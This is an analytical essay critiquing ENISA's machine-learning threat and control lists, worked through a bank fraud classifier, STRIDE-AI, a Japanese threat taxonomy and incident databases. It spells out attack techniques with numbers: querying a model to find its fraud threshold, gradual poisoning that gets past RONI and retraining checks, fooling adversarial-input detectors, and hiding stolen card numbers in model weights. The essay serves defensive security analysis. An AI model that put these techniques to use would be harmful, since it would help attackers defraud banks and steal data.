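Defensive distillation should be removed from ENISA's list of controls. ENISA writes that it "may allow deep neural networks to better deal with evasion attacks", but Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* showed that it adds little protection. ENISA lists that paper twice in its references, as items 33 and 100. Annex B cites item 100 as a source on evasion, but ENISA overlooked the paper's finding about distillation. Annex C cites neither item for that control, though it twice cites the paper that proposed the method.

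The inventors of defensive distillation later revised their method to avoid the vanishing gradient. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) reports that they said its most appealing feature was that the defender doesn't have to generate adversarial examples. This saves computation, but the tutorial also describes a test on text-processing networks in which distillation made little or no difference to robustness.

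### Masked gradients and hidden scores

Gradient masking means making a model's gradient useless to an attacker. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, notes that defensive distillation can be seen as an example. Annex C lists gradient masking as the only technique for reducing the information a model gives. This is an odd match because ENISA defines that control in terms of outputs, such as showing users only the predicted class and not its probability.

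*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the main test of masking, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Its attacks got around seven of them, six completely and one partially. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways masking defences spoil the gradient: a step with no usable derivative, randomness, and long chains of repeated computation that make the gradient vanish or explode.

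An attacker can often work around the first two quite easily. If a model rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, but the attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient because the rounded picture is close to the original. If the model adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Averaging also matters for another of ENISA's controls, altering inputs, because Annex C suggests data randomisation for it. A developer who uses randomisation should test it against an attacker who averages. Gradient masking itself should be dropped, like distillation, because it can make a weak model pass a security test.

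Hiding probability scores is more useful, but it doesn't stop an attacker. Suppose a fraudster sees only whether the bank asks for confirmation, which it does for scores above 0.2. He wants to know how much he can spend at an electronics shop abroad without being asked to confirm. He tries €1,000, then €500 or €1,500 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range. Ten tries narrow the range from €2,000 to about €2, and he finds that the limit is €707. If he does the same for a domestic shop, he finds a limit of €1,707 and learns that being abroad raises the score as much as spending an extra €1,000.

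With the scores hidden, the fraudster needed more queries, and he still doesn't know the scores. ENISA acknowledges that attackers can often manage with minimal information and that more queries may defeat the control. Hiding scores is still an easy way to slow attackers down, and it works best if someone notices ten trial purchases in a row. But it also withholds information from honest users, such as a doctor who may need to know whether a diagnosis was 55% or 95% likely.

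### Detectors for adversarial examples

The small detector network that ENISA suggests is a model too, so it has weaknesses of its own. An attacker who knows its parameters can search for an input that fools both networks at once, by minimising a combined penalty:

(penalty for missing the chosen wrong answer) + *c* · (detector's suspicion)

The constant *c* sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying undetected. Carlini and Wagner tested detectors in a 2017 paper, and according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), their attack bypassed ten detection methods. ENISA's reference list also includes this paper. Annex C cites it for resilient model design and, strangely, for differential privacy, but not for detectors.

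Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary inputs. Out of a million inputs, it will flag 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless inputs, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A detector can still catch careless attackers and give investigators a lead, but no one should consider a model safe because it has one.

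### Cleaning the training data

ENISA gives no success rates for its techniques against poisoning, but simple examples show where they can fail. RONI rejects records that make the model worse. In the earlier example, it caught the poisoned record, which had a value of 12, when the bank tested that record against ten trusted genuine payments averaging 2.

A patient criminal would submit payments of 6 instead. One such record raises the genuine average to 26/11, or about 2.36, and the threshold from 5 to 5.18. The model still catches the known fraud of 5.2, so the bank accepts the record. If 50 such records join 100 genuine payments in a training set, the average rises to 3.33 and the threshold to 5.67, and the model misses the fraud. RONI tests records one at a time, so it can miss damage that builds up. It is also a poor test for backdoors, which barely affect accuracy on ordinary inputs.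 It requires retraining the model for every record it checks.

TRIM evaluates the records together. For example, if four flats of 80 square metres sold for 220, 230, 250 and 260 thousand euros, the right estimate is their average, 240. A fifth record, falsely entered at 40, lowers the estimate to 200. TRIM drops the record with the largest error, which is the false one, and the estimate returns to 240.

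If the attacker enters 215 instead, the estimate is 235, and the honest sale at 260 has the largest error. TRIM drops that sale and keeps the false record, and the estimate settles at about 229. That is off by 11, compared with 40 for the crude attack without TRIM. This is a reasonable result for a defence, since it limits the harm even when it removes the wrong record. However, the user has to guess how many records are bad, and TRIM tends to discard unusual but genuine sales.

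Both techniques are worth using with these limits in mind. Having people review important records, as ENISA suggests, also helps because a reviewer can ask where a record came from, and neither calculation checks this.

### STRIP

STRIP, the test for backdoors, alters an image by blending it with others. Its measure of how much the model's answers vary is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of blended copies that get answer *i*. Suppose a tester blends a photograph of an ordinary stop sign with ten other pictures, and the model gives four answers, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The entropy is then about 1.85 bits. If the sign has the yellow square from the *BadNets* experiment on it, the backdoored model may answer "speed limit" all ten times, and the entropy is zero. The tester flags inputs whose entropy is unusually low.

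STRIP assumes that the trigger works whatever else is in the picture. An attacker who knows this could train a backdoor that needs two things at once, such as the yellow square and a stop sign beneath it. Blending may blur the sign so much that the backdoor doesn't activate, and the model's answers would then vary as they do for a clean image. STRIP therefore suits simple triggers. A clean result doesn't prove that a downloaded model is safe, so the test can't replace getting models from reliable sources, as ENISA advises.

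### Differential privacy

The limit that differential privacy sets on the influence of a single record has an exact definition. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and *M* a training method that involves some randomness. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

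This ε measures privacy loss, so smaller is better. It is unrelated to the ε in evasion attacks. The second number, δ, allows for a very small probability that the limit on privacy loss fails. If δ is zero, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a particular person's record was in the training data by at most e^ε. The following table shows how confident the attacker could become.

| ε | Odds multiply by at most | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
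|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

Shokri and colleagues' attack on the Google model correctly flagged nearly all training records and wrongly flagged about 6% of other records, so a flag multiplied the odds that a record was in the training data by about 16. Since e^2.75 is roughly 16, a differential privacy guarantee with ε below 2.7 and a negligible δ would have ruled out that result. At ε = 8, the formal guarantee is very weak, although real attacks may be much less successful than it allows.

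A common way to get the guarantee is to cap each record's influence on every training step and then add random noise. Suppose the cap is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. If a step averages over 100 payments, the noise in the average is about 0.05. With 10,000 payments it is 0.0005. A large dataset therefore limits the loss of accuracy, though the loss is greater for rare cases. ENISA's warning about performance is justified, because a model that can't depend much on any one record will learn little from a handful of unusual frauds.

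Annex C instead lists techniques such as PATE, in which several models trained on separate parts of the data vote on the labels used to train a new model, and noise is added to their votes.

Differential privacy has the strongest case of any machine learning control on ENISA's list, because its guarantee is mathematically proven and holds even against attackers who know exactly how the method works. But ENISA's recommendation to use it "to a sufficient degree" is too loose, because ENISA doesn't suggest a value for ε or say what counts as one record. If the bank protects single payments with ε = 1, a customer with ten payments in the data has a guarantee of only ε = 10. Differential privacy also doesn't stop someone from copying the model.

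### Federated learning

In federated learning, each organisation trains the shared model on its own data and sends only the changes in the parameters to a central server, which averages them. ENISA recommends this to reduce the risk of data breaches. It removes the need to collect everyone's records in one place, but the parameter changes can still reveal records.

Suppose a bank computes an update from one payment, the €900 fraud with features (0.45, 1, 1). The model's score was 0.27 and the label is 1. For logistic regression with its usual penalty, the gradient for *b* is the score minus the label, or −0.73. The gradient for each weight is that number times the feature, which gives −0.33, −0.73 and −0.73. Anyone who sees the update can divide the weight gradients by the gradient for *b* and recover all three of the payment's features, 0.45, 1 and 1. An update based on thousands of payments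 mixes them together, which makes this much harder but doesn't guarantee privacy.

A participant can also poison the model. If ten banks take part and the server averages their updates, a dishonest bank can multiply its update by ten and move the shared model by the full amount it wants. The server can cap the size of updates, but it can't inspect the payments behind them, so RONI and human review are difficult to apply.

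The recommendation still applies to organisations that can't or shouldn't pool their data. ENISA's only reference for it is a French work listed without a link. If the updates are sensitive, the participants can add differential privacy, which reduces accuracy further.

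## Applying the two reports to a real system

In the 2020 report, ENISA defines threat modelling as identifying threats "and eventually listing and prioritizing them", but none of the report's five steps covers prioritizing. The steps are to set security objectives, survey the system, and identify its assets, the threats to those assets, and its vulnerabilities.

The bank's fraud classifier can illustrate how much the method helps an analyst. Suppose the bank now sends each payment's score to the merchant, who uses it to decide whether to ship the goods. Every Sunday the bank retrains the model on payments that cardholders disputed and on a feed of known frauds bought from a data company. The training program uses an open-source library.

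### Objectives, survey and assets

For the first step, the bank might pick integrity, availability, confidentiality and accountability from ENISA's 13 security properties. These words are too vague to check, so the analyst should turn each into a statement that could prove false. The four statements might be that only the fraud team decides what counts as fraud, that every payment gets a score within two seconds, that no merchant can work out the model's weights, and that staff can trace each score to the version of the model that produced it. ENISA doesn't ask for such statements, but the fifth step is hard to carry out without them.

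The survey follows a payment through the system. The merchant sends the payment, and the model scores it and returns the score. Weeks later the cardholder may dispute the payment, and a clerk records it as fraud. On Sunday the training program loads the library, combines the disputes with the purchased feed and produces a new model, which replaces the old one on Monday.

The map shows that cardholders help decide what counts as fraud, and that three other groups of outsiders can influence or observe the model: the data company, the library's developers and the merchants. It also contains a feedback loop. If a merchant refuses a payment because of a high score, nobody will dispute that payment, so the model's scores partly determine which examples it learns from next.

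ENISA's inventory has entries for most of the bank's assets, including the labelled payments, the library, the trained model, the data company and the weekly maintenance. It leaves out the scores, so the analyst has to add them. A less obvious entry is "high-level test cases", which are inputs for testing a model. They include some of special interest, because a model can do well on average and badly on a particular kind of input. The bank might set aside 400 confirmed frauds as test cases.

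### Translating threats into controls

The 2020 list has no controls, so the analyst has to find the matching threats in the 2021 list. ENISA writes that all the threats in the 2021 report relate to the earlier report and that it mapped them to AI assets, but it doesn't include a table matching the two lists. The third column below is therefore a judgement, and another analyst might fill it in differently. The last column gives only the most relevant controls.

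| What could happen | 2020 threat | 2021 threat | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals dispute their own honest purchases | Manipulation of labelled data | Poisoning (label modification) | Use reliable sources; remove suspicious records |
| The data company supplies false records | Compromise of data brokers/providers | Poisoning | Control all data; use reliable sources |
| Someone hides malicious code in the library | Compromise of model frameworks | Compromise of components | Check components for vulnerabilities |
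| A merchant works out the model from its scores | ML model confidentiality | Oracle | Reduce the information the model gives |
| A fraudster adjusts a purchase until it scores low | Adversarial examples | Evasion | Detect adversarial inputs; alter inputs slightly |
| The feed doesn't arrive on Sunday | 3rd party provider failure | Failure or malfunction | Set security requirements for suppliers; include the model in the resilience strategy |

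Some of these matches are awkward. In 2020, ENISA described adversarial examples as data with changes the human eye can't perceive, and in 2021 it defined evasion in terms of small changes. A fraudster who spends €500 instead of €900 makes a large, obvious change. It belongs under evasion because it has the same purpose, but neither definition quite fits.

The library is hard to look up for a different reason. Besides "compromise of model frameworks", the 2020 list has a row called "unauthorized access to models' code". This row describes attackers who insert malicious code into libraries, but its name suggests that someone reads or steals code, so an analyst who searches by name would probably skip it. Vendor lock-in, which could affect a bank that depends on one data company, has no counterpart in the 2021 list.

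The choice of translation can also change which controls the analyst finds. The merchant's attempt to work out the model could be classed as model disclosure instead of an oracle attack. Each category leads to seven controls, five of which are the same. The other two are differential privacy and staff training for oracle attacks, and a risk analysis and the protection of test environments for model disclosure. Neither differential privacy nor a better protected test environment would stop a merchant from copying the model, so the five shared controls matter most in this case.

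### Checking whether the bank is vulnerable

According to ENISA, analysts usually base the fifth step on existing attacks. The bank can therefore try some of them on itself.

Suppose a criminal opens an electronics shop abroad and receives scores as a merchant. He makes two purchases from himself, for €200 and €600, and sees scores of 0.083 and 0.168. Neither attracts attention, because both scores are below 0.2, the level at which the bank asks the cardholder for confirmation. He converts the scores with ln(score / (1 − score)) and gets −2.4 and −1.6, so an extra €400 adds 0.8. A score of 0.2 converts to about −1.39, which he would reach at €707. He now knows how much he can spend with a stolen card at a similar shop without triggering a check. A fraudster who saw only whether the bank asked for confirmation needed ten purchases to find the same limit.

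The bank is vulnerable, and the matching control is to reduce the information the model returns. ENISA suggests that the level of detail could depend on who is asking. The bank could send "low", "medium" or "high" to new merchants and exact scores to those it has known for years. Honest new merchants would also get less detail, so the analyst has to decide how much to withhold.

To test for poisoning, the bank could copy its training data, mark 50 honest payments in the copy as fraud, retrain the model on that copy and count how many of the 400 confirmed frauds it still catches. The bank also needs a rule for what result is acceptable. ENISA mentions a "pre-determined minimum acceptable threshold" in its definition of test cases but gives no advice on how to set one.

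Because the bank retrains every week, a rule that compares each new model only with the last one can miss a gradual attack. Suppose the current model catches 340 of the 400 frauds, and the bank rejects any new model that catches at least ten fewer than the last one. An attacker whose false disputes make each new model miss five more frauds will never trigger the rule, and after eight weeks the model will catch only 300. With a fixed minimum of 330, the bank would reject the third new model, which catches 325. The bank would still have to update the test set as criminals change their methods, and keep unverified disputes out of it. Mauri and Damiani describe attacks that poison the test data themselves, so that a model's measured accuracy differs from its accuracy in use.

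### Thirty-four controls in no particular order

The short table makes choosing controls look easier than it is. In the 2021 report, the full entries for poisoning, oracle attacks, evasion, compromise of components, and failure together list 34 of the 37 controls. An analyst who works through all five steps therefore rules out only three: documentation, the protection of test environments, and federated learning.

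One of the 34 controls is to conduct a risk analysis, which could help narrow down the others. ENISA lists what the analysis should take into account, such as the attacker's motives, the sensitivity of the data and where the application runs. Its examples of how to carry out the analysis include "Establish a formal methodology to analyse risk", but they don't give the bank's analyst a methodology to use.

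A simple risk estimate multiplies the probability of an event by the damage it would do. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that false disputes will spoil the model and cost the bank €400,000. The expected loss is €40,000 a year. Having a person review doubtful disputes costs €15,000 a year. If the review halves the probability, it reduces the expected loss by €20,000 a year, which is more than it costs. If the probability is only 5% to begin with, the reduction is €10,000 and the review isn't worth paying for.

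Neither report helps the bank decide between 5% and 10%, and neither gives the cost of any control or how much damage an attack might do. ENISA notes in a footnote to the 2020 report's list of threat actors that the list implies no ranking by likelihood.

ENISA also gives a reason to distrust calculations like this one. In its pages on data protection, it warns that companies that consider only economic risk may keep postponing security because incidents seem unlikely and they can always invest later. The GDPR requires measures in proportion to the risk to people's rights and freedoms. If a poisoned model gives honest customers high scores, some of them will be unable to buy what they need. The bank's €400,000 figure leaves out this harm, so the bank should estimate it separately, at least roughly.

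### ENISA's case for leaving these steps open

The likelihood and impact of a threat depend on how an organisation uses its system, so ENISA left them to studies of single sectors. In 2021, ENISA again called the context "crucial" and recommended specific use cases and targeted risk assessments.

This is a good reason to leave out the numbers but a weaker one to leave out the procedure. A hospital can't learn anything about its X-ray model from the share of cardholders who lie about their purchases, and that share may differ even between two banks. But every sector could use the same method to score threats, compare controls by cost and effect, and decide when a test has failed, with each organisation supplying its own figures. ENISA seems to agree in part, since it wrote in the conclusions of the 2020 report that common methods and good practices could be valuable across sectors.

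Some of the missing information didn't exist. To choose between two ways of cleaning its training data, the bank would need results from the same test for both. ENISA called for standard benchmarks to be created and enforced so that organisations would use the methods that perform best.

### STRIDE-AI

In *STRIDE-AI* (2021), Mauri and Damiani tried to supply some of the missing steps. They extended the work in a 2022 paper on modelling threats with STRIDE. Their method follows nearly the same five steps as ENISA's and uses the same six asset categories. Damiani was also in ENISA's working group, so the method is more a continuation of ENISA's approach than an independent alternative.

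It mainly adds a systematic way to get from assets to threats, which Mauri and Damiani borrow from failure mode and effects analysis. The people responsible for the assets list what each one is supposed to do. The team identifies which other assets it needs for that, then looks for defects that could stop it from doing its job, along with their causes and effects. Security analysts match each defect to a threat.

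The paper includes questions for the team, such as "What must the asset not do?" and "What has gone wrong with this asset in the past?" The team might answer that the bank's disputes must not let people with an interest in the outcome decide what the model learns. It might also recall that two years ago a clerk entered a batch of disputes twice, which a list of threats wouldn't bring up.

The method then assigns each asset the security properties it needs. Each property is the opposite of one of the six STRIDE threats. Labelled data, for instance, needs integrity and authenticity, so the analyst considers tampering and spoofing (pretending to be someone else). STRIDE-AI also adds "inferences", the results a model computes, which ENISA's inventory omits. It doesn't list confidentiality among the properties inferences need, although the paper mentions eavesdropping on them as a known attack.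 A bank that checked only the table's entry for inferences could therefore miss the merchant who studies its scores, but it would find model extraction under "model parameters".

### The solar power case

Mauri and Damiani applied STRIDE-AI to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Sensors send measurements to the station's data logger, which digitally signs them and forwards them to the energy company, called LIGHT in the paper. LIGHT removes identifying information and passes the data to an outside platform, where the model runs. The predictions return to LIGHT, whose employees use them to plan repairs.

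The researchers focused on two assets, the stream of training data and the trained model. For each threat they drew a tree of the conditions an attacker would need. An attacker could tamper with the training data by adding false measurements or changing the labels on real ones. The digital signature rules out false measurements, so the analyst can delete that branch. It doesn't protect the labels, because LIGHT adds them after the logger has signed the data.

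The case study's most useful finding also applies to the bank. The bank could sign every payment record as soon as it arrives, and the signature would prove that nobody had changed the amount since. But the label comes from the cardholder weeks later, so that signature wouldn't cover it. Neither ENISA report would lead an analyst directly to this problem, because it depends on the order of events in a particular system.

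For the trained model, the researchers considered an attacker who has access to the outside platform and moves the computation from a graphics processor to a CPU. This doubles the delay, so predictions may be out of date when they arrive.

They then ranked the threats with DREAD, a scoring system that rates five aspects of a threat from 1 to 10 and takes the average.

| | Spoofing of training data | Tampering with training data | Tampering with the model |
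|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Reproducibility | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Exploitability | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Affected users | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Discoverability | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

All three threats count as medium risks, so the labels don't help LIGHT decide where to start. The averages do rank the threats, but changing a single rating can alter the order. If another expert rated the discoverability of tampering with the training data at 9 instead of 5, that threat's average would rise to 5.2 and tie for first place. Using an average is also debatable. Tampering with the training data has the highest ratings for both damage and exploitability, and would come first if LIGHT multiplied those two ratings and ignored the rest.

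Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that DREAD's subjective ratings can give inconsistent results and that experts no longer recommend relying on it alone. They say they used it only for a quick preliminary assessment. Their method could have provided a firmer basis, since the severity of a failure's effects can set a minimum for the severity of the threat. But they left the effects out of their tables of failures to keep the illustration simple.

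The case study also ends before any controls are chosen. The 2021 paper promised help with selecting, testing and verifying them. In 2022, Mauri and Damiani wrote that no method of identifying threats is effective without guidance on selecting controls, and that no framework of controls designed for machine learning was available. Earlier in the same paper they described the list of controls in ENISA's 2021 report, so they evidently didn't consider a list enough.

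The reports suggest future work on distributed ledgers, which are shared records that no single participant can secretly alter. For LIGHT, a ledger might expose someone who changed labels after they were recorded. It would help the bank less, because it would preserve a false dispute unchanged.

STRIDE-AI thus improves the third and fourth of ENISA's steps and begins to address priorities. The evidence for it comes from an application by its inventors, who didn't carry out the attacks or compare their results with another method's. Mauri has put the failure analysis and the lists of assets online, so other teams can try the method on their own systems.

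### A sector study on self-driving cars

ENISA's *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021) is an example of the sector studies that ENISA had in mind. ENISA wrote it with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and published it on 11 February 2021, eight weeks after the threat landscape. It covers European and international policy and describes in detail which functions of a self-driving car depend on AI. A carmaker that starts from this description has part of the survey done already, whereas the bank had to map its own system from a generic lifecycle.

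According to Out-Law News, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, the report recommends regular security assessments of AI components throughout their lifecycle, so that a vehicle behaves correctly even in unexpected situations or under attack. It also recommends continuous risk assessment using threat intelligence, which is information about what attackers are currently doing.

This advice suits the bank too, because its model changes every week. An assessment from January is of little use by June, after the model has been through 20 rounds of disputes. The bank should also repeat the assessment whenever it gives a new group of merchants access to scores. But a carmaker or a bank that follows the advice still has to estimate the risks itself. An expert quoted by Out-Law News suggested that in some situations the recommendations could serve as a guide to the minimum measures required.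 Using them this way is a crude way to set priorities, but it would give the bank a place to start among its 34 controls.

### Can people use the lists without expert help?

The healthcare test by von der Assen and colleagues gives some evidence on the third and fourth steps. Four of the seven people tested found every relevant threat, but with so small a sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

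The test tried out ENISA's 2020 lists fairly directly, but those lists contain no controls. Long lists also help most with finding threats, because a user only has to recognise which ones apply. Choosing among 34 controls requires estimates of cost and effect that ENISA's lists don't provide, so success at finding threats is weak evidence of success at choosing controls.

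## How complete the lists were for the systems of their day

ENISA wrote its lists mainly with classifiers and predictors in mind, such as the bank's fraud model, so it is fair to judge the lists by how well they cover those systems. A threat may be missing, its entry may be too vague to act on, or it may appear several times under different names. Omissions do the most harm, because nothing in the lists prompts the bank to look for the missing threat. Repetition, which is common in Annex B of the 2020 report, mostly wastes time and muddles statistics.

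### Promises and results

One stated objective of the 2020 report was to describe "a representative set of attack scenarios/failure modes" for the main lifecycle stages. The report has no chapter or annex of scenarios and no worked use cases. In its summary, ENISA treats scenarios as something others could eventually develop from the list of threats.

A few rows in Annex B come close. Besides the armed man in the "policeman" T-shirt, ENISA describes a group of sensors with permission to update a dataset. If someone nests this group inside many others, it becomes hard to check which permissions each sensor inherits, and an untrusted sensor may gain rights that nobody meant to give it. In another row, an attacker measures how long a database takes to return a public item before and after he inserts it, and infers from the difference whether hidden items exist and how large they are.

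A security team can use these examples to decide what to test, but they all begin with data rather than a model in use, so they hardly represent the twelve lifecycle stages. ENISA kept the promise only if "failure modes" is the part of it that matters, since it derived its threats by asking how each asset could fail.

Other rows are too vague to test anything or to help a bank decide what to do. For "data inference", ENISA says that data and model providers may exploit the threat and that it can lead to "inference of data". For "compromising AI application viability", its explanation is a lack of understanding of what AI is and how to succeed with the business model.

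The 2021 report lists the vulnerabilities that ENISA had postponed, in a table with 63 entries, about 40 of them different. Some are specific, such as sensitive data left unprotected in test environments. Three others are "unidentified" scenarios of disclosure, compromise and failure. Nobody can check a system for an unidentified scenario, so these entries amount to advice to do a risk analysis.

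In 2020, ENISA wrote that future work would extend the landscape beyond machine learning to the other branches of AI "to ensure complete coverage", but its 2021 report narrowed the subject to machine learning algorithms.

For the bank, this gap is small. Suppose it also blocks every payment above €5,000 from a new card, under a rule that an employee wrote by hand. The rule has no training data to poison, but a fraudster can find the limit through trial purchases, and an insider can raise it. ENISA's entries on evasion and insiders would prompt the bank to consider both risks. Neither list has an entry for the problems specific to systems that reason with hundreds of rules, such as rules that contradict each other.

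A more practical gap is infrastructure. The 2020 list only touches on threats to cloud services, networks and sensors, and the 2021 catalog leaves infrastructure out. The bank therefore has a partial list of infrastructure threats with no controls, and a list of controls that ENISA chose for other threats. ENISA's other threat landscapes can fill much of this gap, but a small company may not know that it needs them.

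### A taxonomy that claims to cover more

Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023), at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, published an alternative to ENISA's lists in *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*. They began with the harm an attack can do: a malfunction, exhausted computing resources or leaked information. They then listed the assets in a system's lifecycle and the people who supply or use them, and traced how data flows from one asset to the next. Finally, they searched recent research for controls and matched them to the assets that each attack exploits.

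Kawamoto and colleagues' most useful addition is a way to identify attackers. Whoever supplies an asset can tamper with it, so they recorded the possible suppliers of each one. A training dataset, for example, may come from an outside company or from the developers themselves. Of the 12 main assets, six have two possible suppliers and two have three, which gives 2⁶ × 3² = 576 combinations of suppliers. For the bank, this method would show that the data company could have poisoned the fraud records it sold. Annex B has no column for attackers, so readers have to work out who they might be.

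Kawamoto and colleagues also say that their taxonomy covers a larger class of damage and threats than earlier ones, including those in ENISA's reports. They point to recent attacks that exhaust resources or leak information. An entry-by-entry comparison with ENISA's lists shows a smaller difference than this suggests.

| Attack in the 2023 taxonomy | In ENISA's lists | Is it an addition? |
|---|---|---|
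| Sponge examples | Named in 2021 | No |
| Model extraction, membership inference | Named in 2021 | No |
| Property inference (learning a fact about the training data as a whole) | Covered by the definition of oracle attacks, but not named | Only in detail |
| Poisoning that slows a model down | Covered by the definition of poisoning, but not named | Largely |
| Poisoning that makes a model leak data | Partly covered by a 2020 row on backdoors | Mostly |

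MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, also gave examples of sponge attacks in *Odyssey* (2021), alongside poisoning, evasion and oracle attacks. *Odyssey* came out a month before ENISA's second report. The close agreement between the two lists suggests that ENISA included the main attacks known at the time, though both probably drew on much of the same research.

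ENISA could hardly have named poisoning that slows a model down, because Cinà and colleagues did not publish that attack until 2022. ENISA's broad definition of poisoning still covers it, but a reader might not make the connection. ENISA places denial of service through bad input only at the monitoring stage, so a bank whose model has become slow would check incoming payments and might never suspect the training data.

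Poisoning that leaks data is the clearest omission. Kawamoto and colleagues describe attackers who hide sensitive information in a model and retrieve it once the model is in use. Suppose a contractor trains a neural network inside the bank and isn't allowed to take any files home. The network has a million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number. If he overwrites the last eight bits of each one, no parameter changes by more than about 0.003%, so the network scores payments almost exactly as before. Those bits can hold a million characters, or 62,500 card numbers of 16 digits. When the bank later installs the network on its merchants' computers, an accomplice can extract the card numbers.

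An attacker can also alter the training data so that a later oracle attack reveals more about other people's records. The 2020 row on model backdoors lists a loss of confidentiality, but ENISA means that a model from an outside supplier may expose its own inner workings. Another row covers insiders who expose data, without saying how. A bank that relied on these rows might search the contractor's bag and monitor his email but still pass the stolen card numbers to its merchants.

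In other respects the Japanese taxonomy is much narrower than ENISA's. Kawamoto and colleagues left out accidents, natural causes and ordinary theft, and covered only centralized supervised learning, which excludes federated learning. Most of the 47 rows that ENISA filed outside its three attack categories have no counterpart in their work. Their claim to cover a larger class of threats therefore holds, at most, for deliberate attacks specific to machine learning.

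Kawamoto and colleagues were also more open than ENISA about weak defences. They marked controls that researchers hadn't studied enough, including all six they listed for sponge attacks. ENISA listed one control for sponge examples and gave no such warning about that control specifically.

### Did the listed threats occur?

A taxonomy built from research papers can cover everything in those papers and still miss what happens in practice. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) looked for threats missing from ATLAS, MITRE's public database of attacks on machine learning. ATLAS describes each attack as a series of steps and gives every technique a standard name. At the time it contained 15 cases.

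Tidjon and Khomh searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news about harm involving AI, for the word "attack" in entries from 2018 to 2022. They found 60 distinct entries and matched 13 of them to techniques in ATLAS or its older counterpart for ordinary computer attacks. Merging entries about the same event left eight. They added 14 research papers and reported 32 new scenarios, although eight and 14 add up to 22. They described all the scenarios with existing technique names, so they found new cases for ATLAS but no new kinds of threat.

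The eight incidents say little against ENISA's lists either.

| Incident | Match in ENISA's lists |
|---|---|
| Stickers on a road that could steer a Tesla into the wrong lane (two entries) | Evasion |
| Poachers who got past a South African park's security system and killed four rhinos | Possibly evasion |
| A $35 million bank fraud with a cloned voice | None, because criminals used AI as a tool |
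| An app that spread political propaganda in India | None, for the same reason |
| A pro-Russian disinformation network on Facebook | None, for the same reason |
| A military drone in Libya that may have attacked soldiers without human control | None, because nobody attacked the drone's AI |
| The theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund run by software | None, because the target wasn't a machine learning system |

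Only three of the eight entries concern someone fooling a model, and the two about Tesla seem to describe the same experiment by researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The third, about poachers, is the only one that might describe a criminal attack on a model. If the poachers only stayed out of the cameras' view, they didn't alter any input, and "evasion" would be the wrong label.

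The 15 cases already in ATLAS are better evidence. In one, attackers gave a face recognition system prepared video in place of the live camera image. This attack belongs under evasion, but it also contradicts the 2020 report's assumption that cameras are secure sources of data. Another case, a misconfiguration at the face recognition company Clearview AI, fits the 2020 row on misconfigured systems and supports ENISA's decision to include mistakes as well as attacks.

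A third case is the kind of scenario ENISA had promised. Microsoft's own security teams attacked a machine learning service the company ran for customers. According to Tidjon and Khomh, the teams first gathered public information about the models the company used. They then entered the internal network with valid accounts and found the training data and the model file. They used these to build adversarial examples offline, then sent the examples to the live service and disrupted it.

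ENISA's 2021 lists cover every step: too much public information about a model, weak access protection, disclosure of data and models, and white-box evasion. But they list these as separate entries, so a reader doesn't see that one leads to the next. The sequence matters for defence because the bank can stop such an attack at whichever step is easiest to block. Requiring a second proof of identity at login may be far cheaper than making a model resistant to adversarial examples.

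### Flaws in ordinary software

Tidjon and Khomh also collected 226 catalogued security flaws from 20 machine learning software projects. The most common included buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold, and flaws that let an attacker crash the software. Many came from outside components. Two of these, a data transfer program and a small database, accounted for 33 flaws in TensorFlow, one of the best-known machine learning libraries.

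These numbers measure what developers reported, not what attackers did. Tidjon and Khomh point out that a project with few known flaws isn't necessarily safer, because its maintainers may have chosen not to disclose some. The numbers still support ENISA's view that ordinary software security belongs on the list. Both ENISA reports have an entry for compromised libraries and frameworks.

The entries are too general to warn readers that opening a model file can run malicious code. Many developers save trained models in pickle, a Python file format that can run hidden code as soon as someone opens the file. Tidjon and Khomh rated the flaws linked to pickle as critical on average and found them in four projects. ENISA lists the use of unsafe models as a vulnerability only under poisoning, where the concern is that a model gives wrong answers. A bank that follows this entry might download a model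 and test it for backdoors with STRIP, but it has to open the file to run the test, and doing so may run the attacker's code on its computer.

### The failure without an attacker

None of this evidence can show how often each threat occurs, because researchers choose targets that interest them and news databases contain what journalists noticed. Tidjon and Khomh cite a 2021 survey in which gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, was the most popular type of model, but it doesn't appear in any of their attack scenarios. They suggest that this is partly because attacks that need a gradient don't work well on trees. A bank that uses gradient boosting can't conclude from its absence there that nobody will attack the bank's model.

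The 2025 *Standardized Threat Taxonomy* found that misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in practice, and ENISA's coverage is weakest in these two areas. Models often become unreliable because the world changes. Suppose a customer buys a €1,600 television at a domestic shop, and the bank's model gives the purchase a score of 0.17. After prices rise by 10%, the same television costs €1,760 and scores 0.22, so the bank asks for confirmation. Across all the bank's customers, these extra requests become a costly nuisance, although nobody attacked the model and every component works as designed.

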